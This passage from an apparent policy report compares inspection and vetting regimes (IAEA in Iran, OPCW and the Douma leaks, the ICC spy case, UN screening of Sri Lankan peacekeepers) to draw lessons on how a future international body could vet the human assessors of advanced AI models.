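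An AI body could not easily copy the nationality rule. The rule worked for the Libyan papers because all five nuclear-weapon states already had better designs. But a new method of attacking computer networks may be unknown to every government, including the company's own. Even though China has excellent AI laboratories, a Chinese assessor could still learn something valuable from an American model's log. If assessors had to come from states that already knew the secret, they would often all be Americans judging an American company.

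A physical seal would also be less useful. It can show whether someone has opened a box of papers, but copying a digital file leaves the original unchanged.

### Iran removes its most experienced inspectors

Iran has used its right of objection more aggressively than most countries. On 16 September 2023 it withdrew the designations of several experienced inspectors, having recently removed another. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Grossi (2023) said that Iran had now removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. The removed inspectors had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". Enrichment turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or, if taken further, into material for a bomb.

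Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023) cited an unnamed diplomat in Vienna who said that Iran had removed all the French and German members of the team, which already had no Americans or Britons. This account fits the Iranian foreign ministry's explanation, reported in Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023), that the move was retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain.

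That explanation concerned governments, not anything the inspectors had done. The agency paid them, and its Statute forbade them to take instructions from the French or German government, but they lost their access because of those governments' policies. Agency employment protects inspectors from their own governments, but it did not stop Iran from treating them as representatives of their countries.

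Grossi conceded that the agreement "formally permitted" the withdrawals but condemned them as "disproportionate and unprecedented". Iran had barred 38 inspectors in January 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions, so "unprecedented" was a slight overstatement. France, Germany, Britain and the United States also protested in the *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023), published by the German Federal Foreign Office. As members of the Board, they were entitled to protest, but Western support for the inspectors was unlikely to change Iran's mind about whom the inspectors served.

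The agency's formal remedy was slow and weak. In November 2023 Grossi told the Board that Iran was not cooperating as required, but the Board took no action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. In June 2024, almost nine months after the inspectors lost their access, the Board passed a resolution calling on Iran to reverse the withdrawals (quoted in IAEA, 2024), but the resolution could not itself restore that access.

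It is hard to say how much the removals damaged the inspections, but the remaining inspectors could evidently still measure Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium. The agency went on working in Iran until June 2025. It estimated that by then Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and it had verified 432.9 kilograms of this.

But measuring declared material is routine work. An expert is most useful when something in a plant looks slightly wrong, as the drier at Al Hakam did to UNSCOM's inspectors. Nobody can count the problems that the missing inspectors would have noticed. Iran may simply have removed everyone with a French or German passport, rather than choosing people for their skill. Either way, the IAEA lost inspectors who had spent years learning how Iran's enrichment plants worked.

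### Accusations of spying

On 14 May 2025, agency inspectors visited Iran's Fordow enrichment plant. They took some pages of a questionnaire about the plant's design back to Vienna instead of returning them to the agency's workplace at Fordow. The agency gave the pages back on 26 May and told Iran the next day that it regretted the oversight.

Less than three weeks later, on 13 June, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and Fordow was among the plants hit. The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began and by the end of the month had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA* says that Iran expelled inspectors on 4 July, but the agency's reports consistently describe the departure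 as the agency's own decision.

Iranian politicians now accused the inspectors of spying. Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chair of the parliament's national security committee, alleged that inspectors had hidden microchips in their shoes (Iran International, *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges*, 2025). Iran International also reported that the newspaper Kayhan, which is close to the Supreme Leader, cited the alleged devices and wrote that Iran must "blind the eyes of Mossad and the CIA". A senior judicial official suggested trying Grossi in his absence for false reports that, according to Iran, had enabled the attacks. In September Nabavian called Grossi a spy (Iran International, *Iran lawmaker calls Grossi a Mossad agent, urges arrest*). Iran International is a London-based broadcaster hostile to the Iranian government, but these were public statements.

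Iran's formal complaint was much narrower. In a letter of 14 August 2025, it objected to two inspectors because of the Fordow pages, which it called a breach of the safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which describes the incident, records no complaint about microchips. The letter would have been an obvious place to mention them if Iranian security officers had found any, so the allegation is probably false.

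The complaint about the pages had some substance, since the agency admitted that they described part of the plant's interior and should not have left. It denied that they compromised Fordow's security, and called the removal of the two inspectors unjustified because nobody had breached confidentiality. The agency may well be right, but Iran had to take its word that nobody had copied the pages in the twelve days they were away. There is no public evidence that anyone copied them, or that the pages helped the United States or Israel choose a target.

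Iranian politicians called IAEA inspectors spies once the country was under attack, even though Iran had approved everyone they accused. Iran had received the inspectors' names, could search its own files on them, and could have removed any of them at any time. A right to object to inspectors may persuade a government to let them in, but it does not ensure that the government will defend them later.

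Some Iranian politicians wanted to go further and choose the inspectors' nationality. In August 2025 the lawmaker Alaeddin Boroujerdi said that only Russian inspectors could visit the nuclear power station at Bushehr, according to The Caspian Post's *Iranian MP* (2025). Russia built Bushehr and supplies its fuel, so a Russian inspector would have been checking her own country's project. The agency inspected the plant twice, on 27 and 28 August, without publishing the inspectors' nationalities. It is not clear whether the condition was ever official policy.

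### From refusing inspectors to closing sites

In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding regular reports on Iranian nuclear material. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while the threat of attack continued. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February.

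The agency's inspectors returned to Bushehr in early June. Later that month US Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran would readmit UN inspectors, but the Iranian foreign ministry replied the next day that it had no plans to let them into the damaged sites (Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect* (2026)). In August Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that inspectors could not visit those sites until a protocol for wartime inspections was approved (Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026)).

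The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) called the referral largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto sanctions. Grossi told the Council in October that giving the agency access was "Iran's legal obligation". The agency has maintained throughout that it will discuss Iran's security concerns, but that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

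By mid-November 2026 the agency knew that Iran's newest enrichment plant was at Isfahan, but still did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material. Inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter, Murphy (2026) reported from the Board's 19 November meeting in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. At the meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the interruption to inspections meant blaming the victim of the attacks (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

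Iran also complained about an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). An inspector who had just walked through a damaged plant would be an obvious target for such an offer. The agency apparently does not conduct background investigations that it could cite to reassure Iran, and even a clean record would not show how an inspector would respond to a large sum of money.

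The agency's June 2026 report sets out the whole dispute without mentioning inspector designations. Once Iran had closed almost every site, it no longer mattered much which inspectors it would accept. A government can stop inspections without a right to object to inspectors, so abolishing that right would not have got anyone into Isfahan. The right is more useful to a government that wants inspections to continue with less expert inspectors, which is roughly what happened between September 2023 and June 2025.

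### Objections to AI assessors

Many states would probably insist on some right to object to individual inspectors before letting foreigners examine their most advanced AI systems. This right gives each state a check that it controls and understands, without requiring states to agree on what makes a person trustworthy. The drawbacks are likely to be greater than in nuclear inspections because so few people are qualified.

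Suppose an AI body employed 40 people who could interpret a novel attack on a computer network: 15 Americans, ten Chinese, five Britons and ten from other countries. If China refused all the Americans and Britons, 20 would be left to assess a Chinese model. If the body also kept Chinese assessors off Chinese cases to avoid a conflict of interest, only ten would remain. China could then try to identify the best of those ten and refuse them too.

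Drafters could limit the damage by adopting the Additional Protocol's rule that an inspector counts as accepted unless the state rejects her by a deadline. They could also cap the number of people a state may refuse. A tight cap would have prevented Iran from removing a third of a core team at once. Or they could forbid a state to remove an assessor who has begun work on a case unless it shows an independent panel evidence of misconduct.

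But each limit on the right to refuse assessors weakens the reassurance that makes the right valuable. A state that has used up its refusals may discover that the next assessor on the list once worked for a hostile intelligence service. The state would want to keep her away from its model, but if the AI body vetted its staff no more closely than the IAEA appears to, it could not tell whether the state was right about her.

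## The chemical weapons inspectorate: a body that grants its own clearances

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) decides for itself which of its employees may see a state's secrets. It tells the state about these employees beforehand, even if they will only read files at headquarters in The Hague. The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members include the United States, Russia and China, so rival states have already accepted an international body that grants its own clearances. But an OPCW clearance provides much less assurance than a NATO one.

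### What the clearance rests on

The convention's rules on secrecy are in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Each post's formal description specifies what confidential information, if any, its holder needs. The holder signs a secrecy agreement that covers her employment and the five years after it. A separate rule forbids her to reveal confidential information after she leaves, with no time limit. When her managers assess her work, they must also consider how well she has protected confidential information.

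The OPCW's *Policy on Confidentiality* (2017) sets out who may see confidential files. Only certain senior officials may grant access, and only to people they supervise whose duties make the file directly relevant. Rank does not entitle anyone to see a file. For the highest of the three classifications, OPCW Highly Protected, these officials must authorise access in writing, case by case. The Director-General, who heads the organisation, has the final say.

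Once the OPCW has granted access, it records who sees each confidential item and when, and it audits the records of access to computer files. Employees normally need a senior colleague's consent to copy Highly Protected material, and each copy gets a number.

Neither the annex nor the policy requires a background investigation, by the OPCW or by the employee's home state. The policy requires only that recruitment take account of the need for "efficiency, competence and integrity". A vacancy notice that closed in February 2026, OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, asks for a degree or equivalent training and at least five years' experience. Recruits must also pass a test of whether they can tolerate the heat inside a sealed protective suit. The notice does not mention a security check, and neither does *Office of Confidentiality and Security*, the OPCW's description of the unit that protects its buildings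 and information. The OPCW may make checks that it does not publicise, but it does not promise its member states any.

The OPCW therefore makes its own decisions on access, but apparently with very few of the checks that independent vetting normally includes. "Clearance" here means that an employee needs certain information for her job and has promised to protect it, so a state learns nothing from it about her debts or foreign contacts.

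States can accept this partly because they control much of what the OPCW takes away. Inspectors may ask only for what they need, and may not record anything unrelated to chemical weapons. An inspected state can keep plans and photographs locked up at the factory. OPCW policy counts even dust as information, since a chemist could analyse it, so inspectors may have to change their clothes or leave contaminated equipment behind. An AI company could similarly let assessors read an attack log only on its own computers, though the assessors would still remember the method.

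### Thirty days' notice

The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before an employee gains access to confidential information about it. The rule covers new recruits and existing staff who change jobs. Russia, for example, would have a month to find out what its intelligence services know about a British analyst before he could read files on Russia.

Neither the annex nor the policy sets out what happens if Russia finds something to object to. It can protest, and the Director-General can give the work to somebody else, but neither text requires him to. The rule for inspectors is stricter. The OPCW gives notice by proposing an inspector's designation, and the state can refuse her, much as it can refuse a nuclear inspector. The state has no such veto over the analyst who reads her report.

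An AI body with few qualified people might want to give governments notice of its clearances but no veto, so that a government could not exclude the best assessors one by one. But a government that had good reason to distrust an analyst, and could not block the clearance, would probably hand over less evidence. A body that suddenly needed another expert also could not wait out a month's notice, so it would have to notify states in advance of everyone it might call on.

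### Penalties for a breach

The Director-General must investigate if a member state alleges a breach, or if the facts support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. He can suspend a suspect or cut off her access in the meantime. Staff must cooperate, but investigators may not coerce them. Under the policy, any unauthorised disclosure is a breach, even by an employee who leaks because she thinks her employer is hiding the truth.

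A state unhappy with the outcome can ask for a hearing before the Confidentiality Commission. Member states nominate its 20 members, four from each region. The commission tries to mediate and, if that fails, can recommend a solution. It can impose one only in a dispute between two states that have both agreed to arbitration.

Serving employees face the usual disciplinary measures. The Director-General can impose three penalties on former employees: a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, and the loss of financial entitlements such as those in its provident fund. He does not have to consult the staff disciplinary committee first.

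Sending a leaker to prison is much harder. The Director-General must first waive the person's immunity, and may consider doing so only if that person was responsible for a serious breach that caused damage. A state must then have a law that covers the offence and be willing to use it. In 1995, before the OPCW existed, a drafting group of its Preparatory Commission recommended asking states once again to study how their courts might try such a case. Under the policy, each state must still work out whether its law applies. If the leaker lives in a country that has not joined the convention, the OPCW can do little more than encourage that country to act. Someone planning to sell an AI attack tool could likewise choose to live in a country where prosecution is unlikely.

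### The Douma leaks

In April 2018 dozens of people died in a reported chemical attack on Douma, a Syrian town near Damascus. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Syria and its ally Russia said that rebels had staged the attack.

In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group that disputed the official account, published an internal OPCW document on its website. Its author, the OPCW inspector Ian Henderson, had studied two gas cylinders found in Douma and thought it more likely that they had been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. According to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026), the OPCW suspended Henderson two days after the document was published and escorted him out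 of the building. Al-Bab, a website on Middle Eastern politics, is strongly critical of Henderson and his supporters.

The Director-General, Fernando Arias, opened an inquiry in July. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that two former inspectors, Henderson and Brendan Whelan, had deliberately broken the rules. It called them Inspectors A and B, but their names were already public. An international tribunal has since set aside the penalty that the OPCW imposed on Whelan.

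According to the OPCW, Henderson was not a member of the fact-finding mission but had helped it in Syria. In July 2018 he approached engineering companies about a study of the cylinders, and the mission's leader told him to stop contacting outsiders. He then recruited university professors, telling them that the OPCW had officially engaged them. He later got written permission from a senior official who did not know about the mission leader's instruction, and assured the official that he would use only publicly available material. Investigators found Highly Protected documents and images on a USB drive he had given the professors. Henderson had also shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who did not need to see it.

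Whelan was part of the mission, but he stayed at its Damascus command post because he had not completed the training required for fieldwork. He helped draft its interim report and left when his contract expired in August 2018. The OPCW found that he kept discussing Highly Protected information with its staff, some of whom had no need to know it, and that a year later he was still trying to recruit them to his campaign against the final report.

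A background investigation would probably not have stopped either man. They had worked for the OPCW for many years, and it had promoted both to team leader before they left and later returned. Even their harshest critics do not say they acted for money or under threat. Arias described them as people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence".

The failure of the OPCW's own controls is more worrying. Henderson had legitimate access because his job had included making an inventory of the Highly Protected information on the cylinders. The rules required a second person's consent before anyone copied such material. Yet nothing in the report suggests that an access log or an audit alerted the OPCW when Highly Protected files ended up on a drive outside the organisation. If the same thing happened at a body that assesses dangerous AI evidence, the drive could hold a working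 attack tool.

### What the inquiry could not establish

The investigators interviewed 29 people and searched email records, but Henderson and Whelan did not cooperate. The OPCW offered to pay for both to come to The Hague and comment on the draft report. Henderson did not reply, and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW rejected. Both had left the OPCW, so it could not threaten to dismiss them.

The inquiry never found out who gave Henderson's assessment to the website, and it concluded that there was not enough evidence to blame either man. Records of who has opened a file are of limited use once several people have seen a document and one of them may have passed it on privately. WikiLeaks also published internal emails and reports on 23 November and 14 December 2019, as Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* recounts. The inquiry's report does not identify who supplied them.

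The choice of investigator was also open to criticism. In *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, Melono (2020) explained that she led the inquiry herself with help from two outside investigators. The policy allows the Director-General to appoint a senior official, but Henderson and Whelan were accusing the OPCW's management of mishandling the Douma investigation, and Melono was the second most senior member of that management. An inquiry led by an outsider would have been more convincing to anyone who did not already trust the OPCW.

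Afterwards the OPCW made confidentiality training compulsory for all staff and required them to confirm every year that they understood their obligations. It also began comparing its rules with those of six other international organisations. The report did not recommend background investigations or mention waiving either man's immunity.

### Whistleblowers or rule-breakers

The inspectors' supporters thought the OPCW was using its secrecy rules to silence dissent. In October 2019 the Courage Foundation, which supports whistleblowers, invited a panel to hear Whelan, who appeared under the name "Alex". According to the Courage Foundation's *Analytical Points* (2019), many of the inspectors who had worked on Douma had no part in the final report and did not know its contents until the OPCW published it. The panel also accused the OPCW of preventing inspectors from raising legitimate concerns.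 Al-Bab replied that the organisers had picked a sympathetic panel.

The OPCW said that it encouraged internal debate and that Whelan had agreed in writing to the interim report. It pointed out that the mission did most of its analysis in the seven months before the final report, after both men had stopped working on the case, so they had not seen much of the evidence. But the OPCW's own rules barred them from seeing that evidence because they no longer needed it for their work, which made it impossible for a dissenter to answer the OPCW's main objection to his views.

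Secrecy also made the findings harder to defend in public. The OPCW did not name the witnesses or the outside experts the mission had consulted, so it was asking people to trust scientists they could not identify. An AI body would have the same difficulty if one of its assessors said publicly that a finding was wrong and the proof was in a log that nobody could publish. It should at least let dissenting assessors appeal to a few senior outsiders who have full access to the evidence.

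Russia treated the inspectors' complaints as evidence that the Douma report was unsound. In January 2020 it arranged an informal meeting of Security Council members at the UN, where Henderson spoke by video. According to a summary the United Nations (2020) circulated, he did not consider himself a whistleblower and held the OPCW "in the highest regard". He wanted scientists and engineers to settle the dispute. The head of a Russian foundation then presented his own investigation of Douma. That April, the Syrian Mission to the OPCW sent the organisation a list of questions about the leak inquiry (*Note Verbal*, 2020). It asked the OPCW to answer the questions and publish them on its website.

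Western governments sided with the OPCW and accused Russia of spreading disinformation. In October 2020 Britain, France, the United States and three other Security Council members voted against letting José Bustani address the Council. Bustani, a former head of the OPCW, had sat on the Courage Foundation's panel. Another OPCW team later tested several Russian-backed theories, including the claim that rebels had planted the cylinders, and could not substantiate them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. Russia and Syria refused to cooperate with that team and called it illegal.

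Al-Bab suspects that Russia saw Henderson's assessment before the public did. On 26 April 2019, more than two weeks before the assessment appeared online, Russia sent the OPCW a letter that made very similar points about the cylinders. The letter is suggestive, but Russian engineers could have reached the same conclusions from photographs.

Russia had other ways to obtain the OPCW's secrets. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers in a car park beside the OPCW's headquarters, trying to break into its wireless network. The next day Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read out part of a confidential laboratory report from the OPCW's investigation of the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. Vetting the OPCW's staff would not have prevented the attempted hack, or stopped Lavrov from quoting a report his government already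 had.

Whelan challenged his punishment before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. The tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022, which had censured him and barred him from future employment there. Almassian reports in *Whistleblower Vindicated* that the tribunal found the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges. It awarded him €2,000 in costs and €20,000 in damages, though he had first asked for €350,000 in damages.

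The tribunal did not rule on what happened in Douma. Whelan (2026) wrote that the judgment "isn't an absolute win", though several of his supporters called it a vindication. It does show that the OPCW could not get even a letter of censure upheld, after what Whelan described as six years of legal wrangling. The case was long even though the policy has a short procedure for former staff.

### The seven-year limit

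The OPCW describes itself as "a non-career organisation with limited staff tenure". Professional staff may serve at most seven years in total, and a new inspector starts on a two-year contract with six months' probation. Tenure limits are usually meant to bring in people with recent technical experience and to share posts among more countries. They also prevent a small group of officials from running an organisation for decades.

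If every inspector stayed for the full seven years and departures were evenly spread, the OPCW would have to replace a seventh of them each year, and the average inspector would have served three and a half years. Many of the OPCW's cases last far longer. Syria declared its chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013. In 2026, Al-Bab noted, the OPCW still had 19 unresolved issues with that declaration and was reviewing more than 50,000 pages of documents from Syria's new government. An inspector who joined in 2013 and worked on Syria from the start would normally have had to leave by 2020.

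The OPCW has sometimes recovered lost experience by rehiring people. Henderson first worked there for eight and a half years and Whelan for more than 13, so it must have applied its tenure limit loosely in its early days or made exceptions. It rehired both at a lower grade than before. A former team leader who returns in a junior role may find it hard to accept a colleague's instructions, though there is no evidence that this caused the Douma dispute.

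Whelan's second departure shows another problem with temporary contracts. He left halfway through an investigation whose first report he had helped write, with strong views about the case but no further right to see the evidence. An AI body could reduce this risk by extending an assessor's contract until her current case is finished.

Losing technical skills when staff leave might matter less in AI than in chemical weapons. If an assessor had joined an AI body in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, little of what she knew then about testing models would still be useful. But her departure would be a serious loss if she were the only person who remembered how a company had concealed a result four years earlier.

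The limit also affects whom an inspector wants to please. Her government cannot recall her, as it could a seconded expert, but she will need another job within seven years. The OPCW recruits from the chemical industry, armed forces and chemical defence, and many inspectors presumably go back there. An inspector who hopes to work for a large chemical company next has some reason to avoid a quarrel with it. The limit also weakens one of the OPCW's few penalties, because a ban on future OPCW employment means little to someone who has already served the maximum term.

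An AI assessor would most likely go on to work for one of the companies whose models she had judged, probably at a much higher salary. Five years of secrecy after she left might be long enough to protect an attack method, since most software flaws are fixed by then, but it would be much too short to protect the identity of an intelligence source. The agreement also could not stop her new employer from benefiting from what she had learned about its competitors, as long as she never repeated a confidential fact.

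## What international bodies can find out alone: a spy at the war crimes court and the screening of peacekeepers

The OPCW trusts its staff with secrets after very few checks. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes, has its own vetting office, but a Russian intelligence officer passed its checks in 2022. The UN had more success with Sri Lankan peacekeepers. With help from the country's human rights commission, it kept out several dozen soldiers and police officers who might have been involved in abuses. Neither the court nor the UN can investigate people as a state can, so the two cases give a fair idea of what an AI body could learn about its assessors on its own.

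### The intern from Brazil

Sergey Cherkasov, born in Russia in 1985, worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The court knew him as Victor Muller Ferreira, a Brazilian almost four years younger. Such officers, whom intelligence services call "illegals", live abroad for years under foreign identities, with no visible link to Russia.

An FBI affidavit of March 2023, published by the US Department of Justice, traces the spy's career. He obtained Brazilian identity papers in 2010 and later took a master's degree in Washington. From January 2020 he applied for jobs at the UN, the International Criminal Court (ICC), American think tanks and banks, and companies whose posts required a security clearance. In March 2022 he drafted a message to his handlers saying he had "passed the security checks of ICC". He was to spend six months as an unpaid junior analyst in the section that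 handles preliminary examinations. Russia had invaded Ukraine a few weeks earlier, and the court's prosecutor had announced an investigation within days of the invasion.

The Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD (2022), thought he could have gathered information at the court, recruited sources, got into its computer systems and perhaps influenced its cases. An unpaid intern with a pass and a login can do all this, so an AI body would have to vet people according to what they can access, whatever their rank.

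### What the court checked

The International Criminal Court does not appear to have published what it checked in Cherkasov's case. In *Internship*, a notice for a different internship that closed in December 2022, the court asked for a short motivation letter, two references and copies of university documents.

Cherkasov could supply a real degree and a real academic reference. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that Johns Hopkins University had confirmed he enrolled in 2018 and graduated in 2020. Eugene Finkel, an expert on genocide who had taught him there, wrote him a strong reference for the internship at the court.

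The court had also run a vetting programme for years. In a vacancy notice for a vetting officer, the International Criminal Court (2016) said that it verified recruits' personal histories and checked their criminal records. The officer would deal daily with the AIVD and Interpol, which both helped to screen people. It is not clear whether either screened Cherkasov. If they did, they probably searched under the name Ferreira, which they had no reason to have on file.

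The spy's passport, voter registration card and certificate of military service were all authentic, according to a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald republished in 2025. The weak point was his birth certificate, a real document for a person who had never existed. It named a real Brazilian woman as his mother, but when police found her family, they learned that she had never had a child.

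The court could not have sent detectives to question a dead woman's relatives in Brazil. It could have asked the Brazilian government to do so, but it had no obvious reason to doubt a genuine passport. American officials, who have far greater resources, had given the spy two visas.

### Who caught him

In early April 2022 the AIVD sent a report on Cherkasov to the Dutch immigration service, which refused him entry at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport and sent him back to Brazil (Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, *Nationale Veiligheid*, 2022). The Dutch authorities also informed the court.

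The original tip seems to have come from the Americans. emptywheel's *The Yahoos in Brazil Identified in Sergey Cherkasov’s Complaint* quotes a Washington Post report that the Dutch acted on information from the FBI. The CIA alerted the Brazilian police, who arrested Cherkasov soon after his return. How the Americans identified him is not public. A Brazilian court sentenced him to 15 years in prison for fraud, a sentence later reduced to five.

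The police then searched millions of Brazilian records for other people who had valid birth certificates but had left no trace of a childhood in the country. In all, they identified at least nine Russian officers with Brazilian identities, including Cherkasov. Only a state could have run that search, and Brazil began it only after another state's warning.

A Brazilian clearance would probably not have stopped him, because Brazil had issued his papers and believed they were genuine. An investigation to NATO's standard for secret material would have covered his previous five years, when he really had studied in Washington and rented a flat. It would also have confirmed his date and place of birth, but from the same false record. A Russian clearance would have been worthless because Russia had sent him.

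The information therefore came from a country that had not nominated him, was not his supposed home and is not a member of the court. An AI body could improve its chances of getting a similar warning by asking many governments about each candidate, including governments that distrust one another.

But the Dutch did not need the court's agreement to keep Cherkasov out, because they control their own border. The country that hosted an AI body would have the same power, and could turn away an honest Chinese or American assessor by citing intelligence it refused to show anyone.

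### What the court has changed

The court's spokesperson said in 2022 that the court took such threats very seriously and would keep working with the Netherlands. The court does not seem to have announced any reforms in response to the case, but its later vacancy notices give some idea of its current practice.

In September 2026 the International Criminal Court (2026) advertised for another vetting officer. The officer would contact former employers, verify degrees with universities, search public sources, and interview candidates about gaps and contradictions. The notice describes these checks in more detail than the one from 2016, but the court may already have been making most of them. The new notice does not name the AIVD or Interpol, but it still mentions liaison with the host country's security agencies, so that cooperation has probably continued. In January 2026 the vetting office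 was also looking for an intern to help with open-source research and risk assessments (International Criminal Court).

The clearest change is that the court can no longer recruit people from countries that have not joined it. It still considered such applicants in 2016, but its member states ended this in December 2024 (the Assembly of States Parties). The rule excludes Russians, Americans and Chinese. However, a nationality rule mostly keeps out people who are honest about where they come from, and this one would not have excluded Cherkasov, who posed as a Brazilian, because Brazil is a member. He was also preparing to apply for citizenship of Portugal, another member.

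Candidates for elected office at the court go through a separate procedure. Coalition for the ICC's *Vetting for all ICC and ASP elections* explains that anyone could confidentially report allegations of serious misconduct, such as bullying or corruption, to the court's oversight office by 30 June 2026. This can work without police powers because the victims and witnesses already know what happened. The UN's screening of peacekeepers also relies on what victims and witnesses know.

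### How the UN screens peacekeepers

The United Nations (2012) adopted its policy on human rights screening in December 2012. The policy covers all UN Secretariat staff and the soldiers and police whom governments lend to the UN. The aim is to exclude people who have committed crimes or violated human rights, including commanders who failed to prevent violations.

Governments have the main responsibility for screening. A state that nominates someone must ensure that the person has no criminal conviction and is not under investigation or prosecution. It must also certify that it knows of no allegation that the person was involved in human rights violations. Each nominee signs a declaration about their own record or explains why they cannot. The UN can then add its own information, mainly from its human rights office. If a declaration or certificate is false, the UN can ask the state to bring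 its people home at the state's expense.

The UN also keeps a database called ClearCheck, so that one part of the organisation does not rehire someone another part has found responsible for sexual misconduct (United Nations, 2019). An AI body and national AI institutes could keep a similar shared record of people who had mishandled hazardous evidence, though it would include only those who had already been caught.

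The UN usually accepts the state's certificate, although a government that tolerates abuse has little incentive to investigate it. Human Rights Watch (2024) cited a UN working group's concern that members of Bangladesh's Rapid Action Battalion, a force long accused of torture, could become peacekeepers without thorough vetting.

### The special procedure for Sri Lanka

The UN decided that a certificate was not enough for Sri Lanka. A UN investigation had estimated that up to 40,000 civilians died in the last stages of the country's civil war in 2009 (Human Rights Watch, 2019). Between 2004 and 2007, more than 100 Sri Lankan peacekeepers were sent home over allegations of sexual abuse and exploitation, and Amnesty International's *Sri Lanka* (2026) found no public sign that any had been convicted over the scandal in Haiti.

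In 2016 Sri Lanka's foreign ministry asked the country's Human Rights Commission, an independent public body, to screen nominees. The commission's *Lessons Learnt During the Human Rights Screening of Personnel Nominated for Service* (2024) gives an unusually frank account of what followed.

The first attempts at screening broke down. In 2017 the commission was checking 200 soldiers for a mission in Mali when the army announced that the UN had already cleared them. Later, 49 soldiers went to Lebanon before the commission had finished screening them. The UN told the government to finish at once and warned that it might send the soldiers home (Inter Press Service).

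In October 2018 the UN gave Sri Lanka two weeks to agree to a formal procedure. Without an agreement, the UN could not guarantee that new Sri Lankan troops would replace those already on missions. The government agreed, and from then on it could nominate only people the commission had cleared. The UN could still reject them. An AI body would have less leverage because few people can interpret an attack log, and it would need them more than their governments would need the posts.

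Each armed service first vetted its own candidates and sent their service histories to the commission. Consultants paid by the UN compared these with a database of public material: UN and government reports, past inquiries, press articles and military websites. They also read court judgments and complaints in the commission's files. The UN's human rights office either reviewed the commission's results or did the first check itself and let the commission review it.

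The commission would refuse any applicant if there were reasonable grounds to believe that they might have been involved in violations, so even an innocent soldier was unlikely to pass if they had held an operational role in an area with recorded wartime violations. This was probably unfair to some applicants, but the commission said in its original rules that serving as a peacekeeper is not a right. An AI body could say the same about access to hazardous evidence.

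The commission screened 3,373 people from 2017 and refused 50, or about 1.5 per cent. It refused 34 of 2,316 soldiers, four of 988 members of the air force, none of six sailors and 12 of 63 police officers (19 per cent), with one more police case still pending. One likely reason for the higher police rate is that the commission handles complaints about police abuse, so it had its own files to search.

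By December 2024, none of the people it had recommended had been sent home from a mission or involved in a violation there. This is encouraging, but nobody knows how many of the people it rejected would have misbehaved, and some abuse on missions may never come to light.

### What the screeners could not see

The commission considered public information inadequate for a fair assessment. The UN's human rights office, which held witness testimony and confidential reports, sometimes rejected people whom the commission had cleared. The commission also refused a police officer whom the UN office had cleared, because it had received a complaint that he was involved in torture. Each had information the other lacked, which is a good argument for having two separate organisations check the same person.

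The commission also looked for contradictions. Army records sometimes placed members of one battalion in different locations at the same time, or gave men in different places the same supervisor. When the commission asked about this, the supervisor's name sometimes changed. From 2023 it formally refused anyone who gave contradictory information without a reasonable explanation.

But the armed services controlled much of the evidence and sometimes refused to answer questions, citing national security. Details of where units had served during the war disappeared from military websites, and the commission advised future screeners to archive such pages early. A government that wanted to place someone at an AI body could likewise take a military laboratory's old staff list offline.

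### What the government said

The Sri Lankan army publicly praised the commission's work (Tamil Guardian's *Hundreds of soldiers deployed on peacekeeping missions confirms Sri Lankan army*), but officials privately pressed the commission to work faster and reverse refusals. The minister of public security once visited its offices to demand clearance for certain police officers. The commission said it never gave in to this pressure.

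Sri Lanka's government disputed the allegations behind the screening. In 2019 it appointed Shavendra Silva, a general whom UN reports linked to wartime abuses, to command the army. Its foreign secretary told the UN's head of peacekeeping that nobody had substantiated or proved any allegation against Silva, and that the UN reports were not credible (the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka to the United Nations). The government wanted proof, but the screening required only reasonable grounds for suspicion. States that joined an AI body would need to agree on one standard before the first disputed case.

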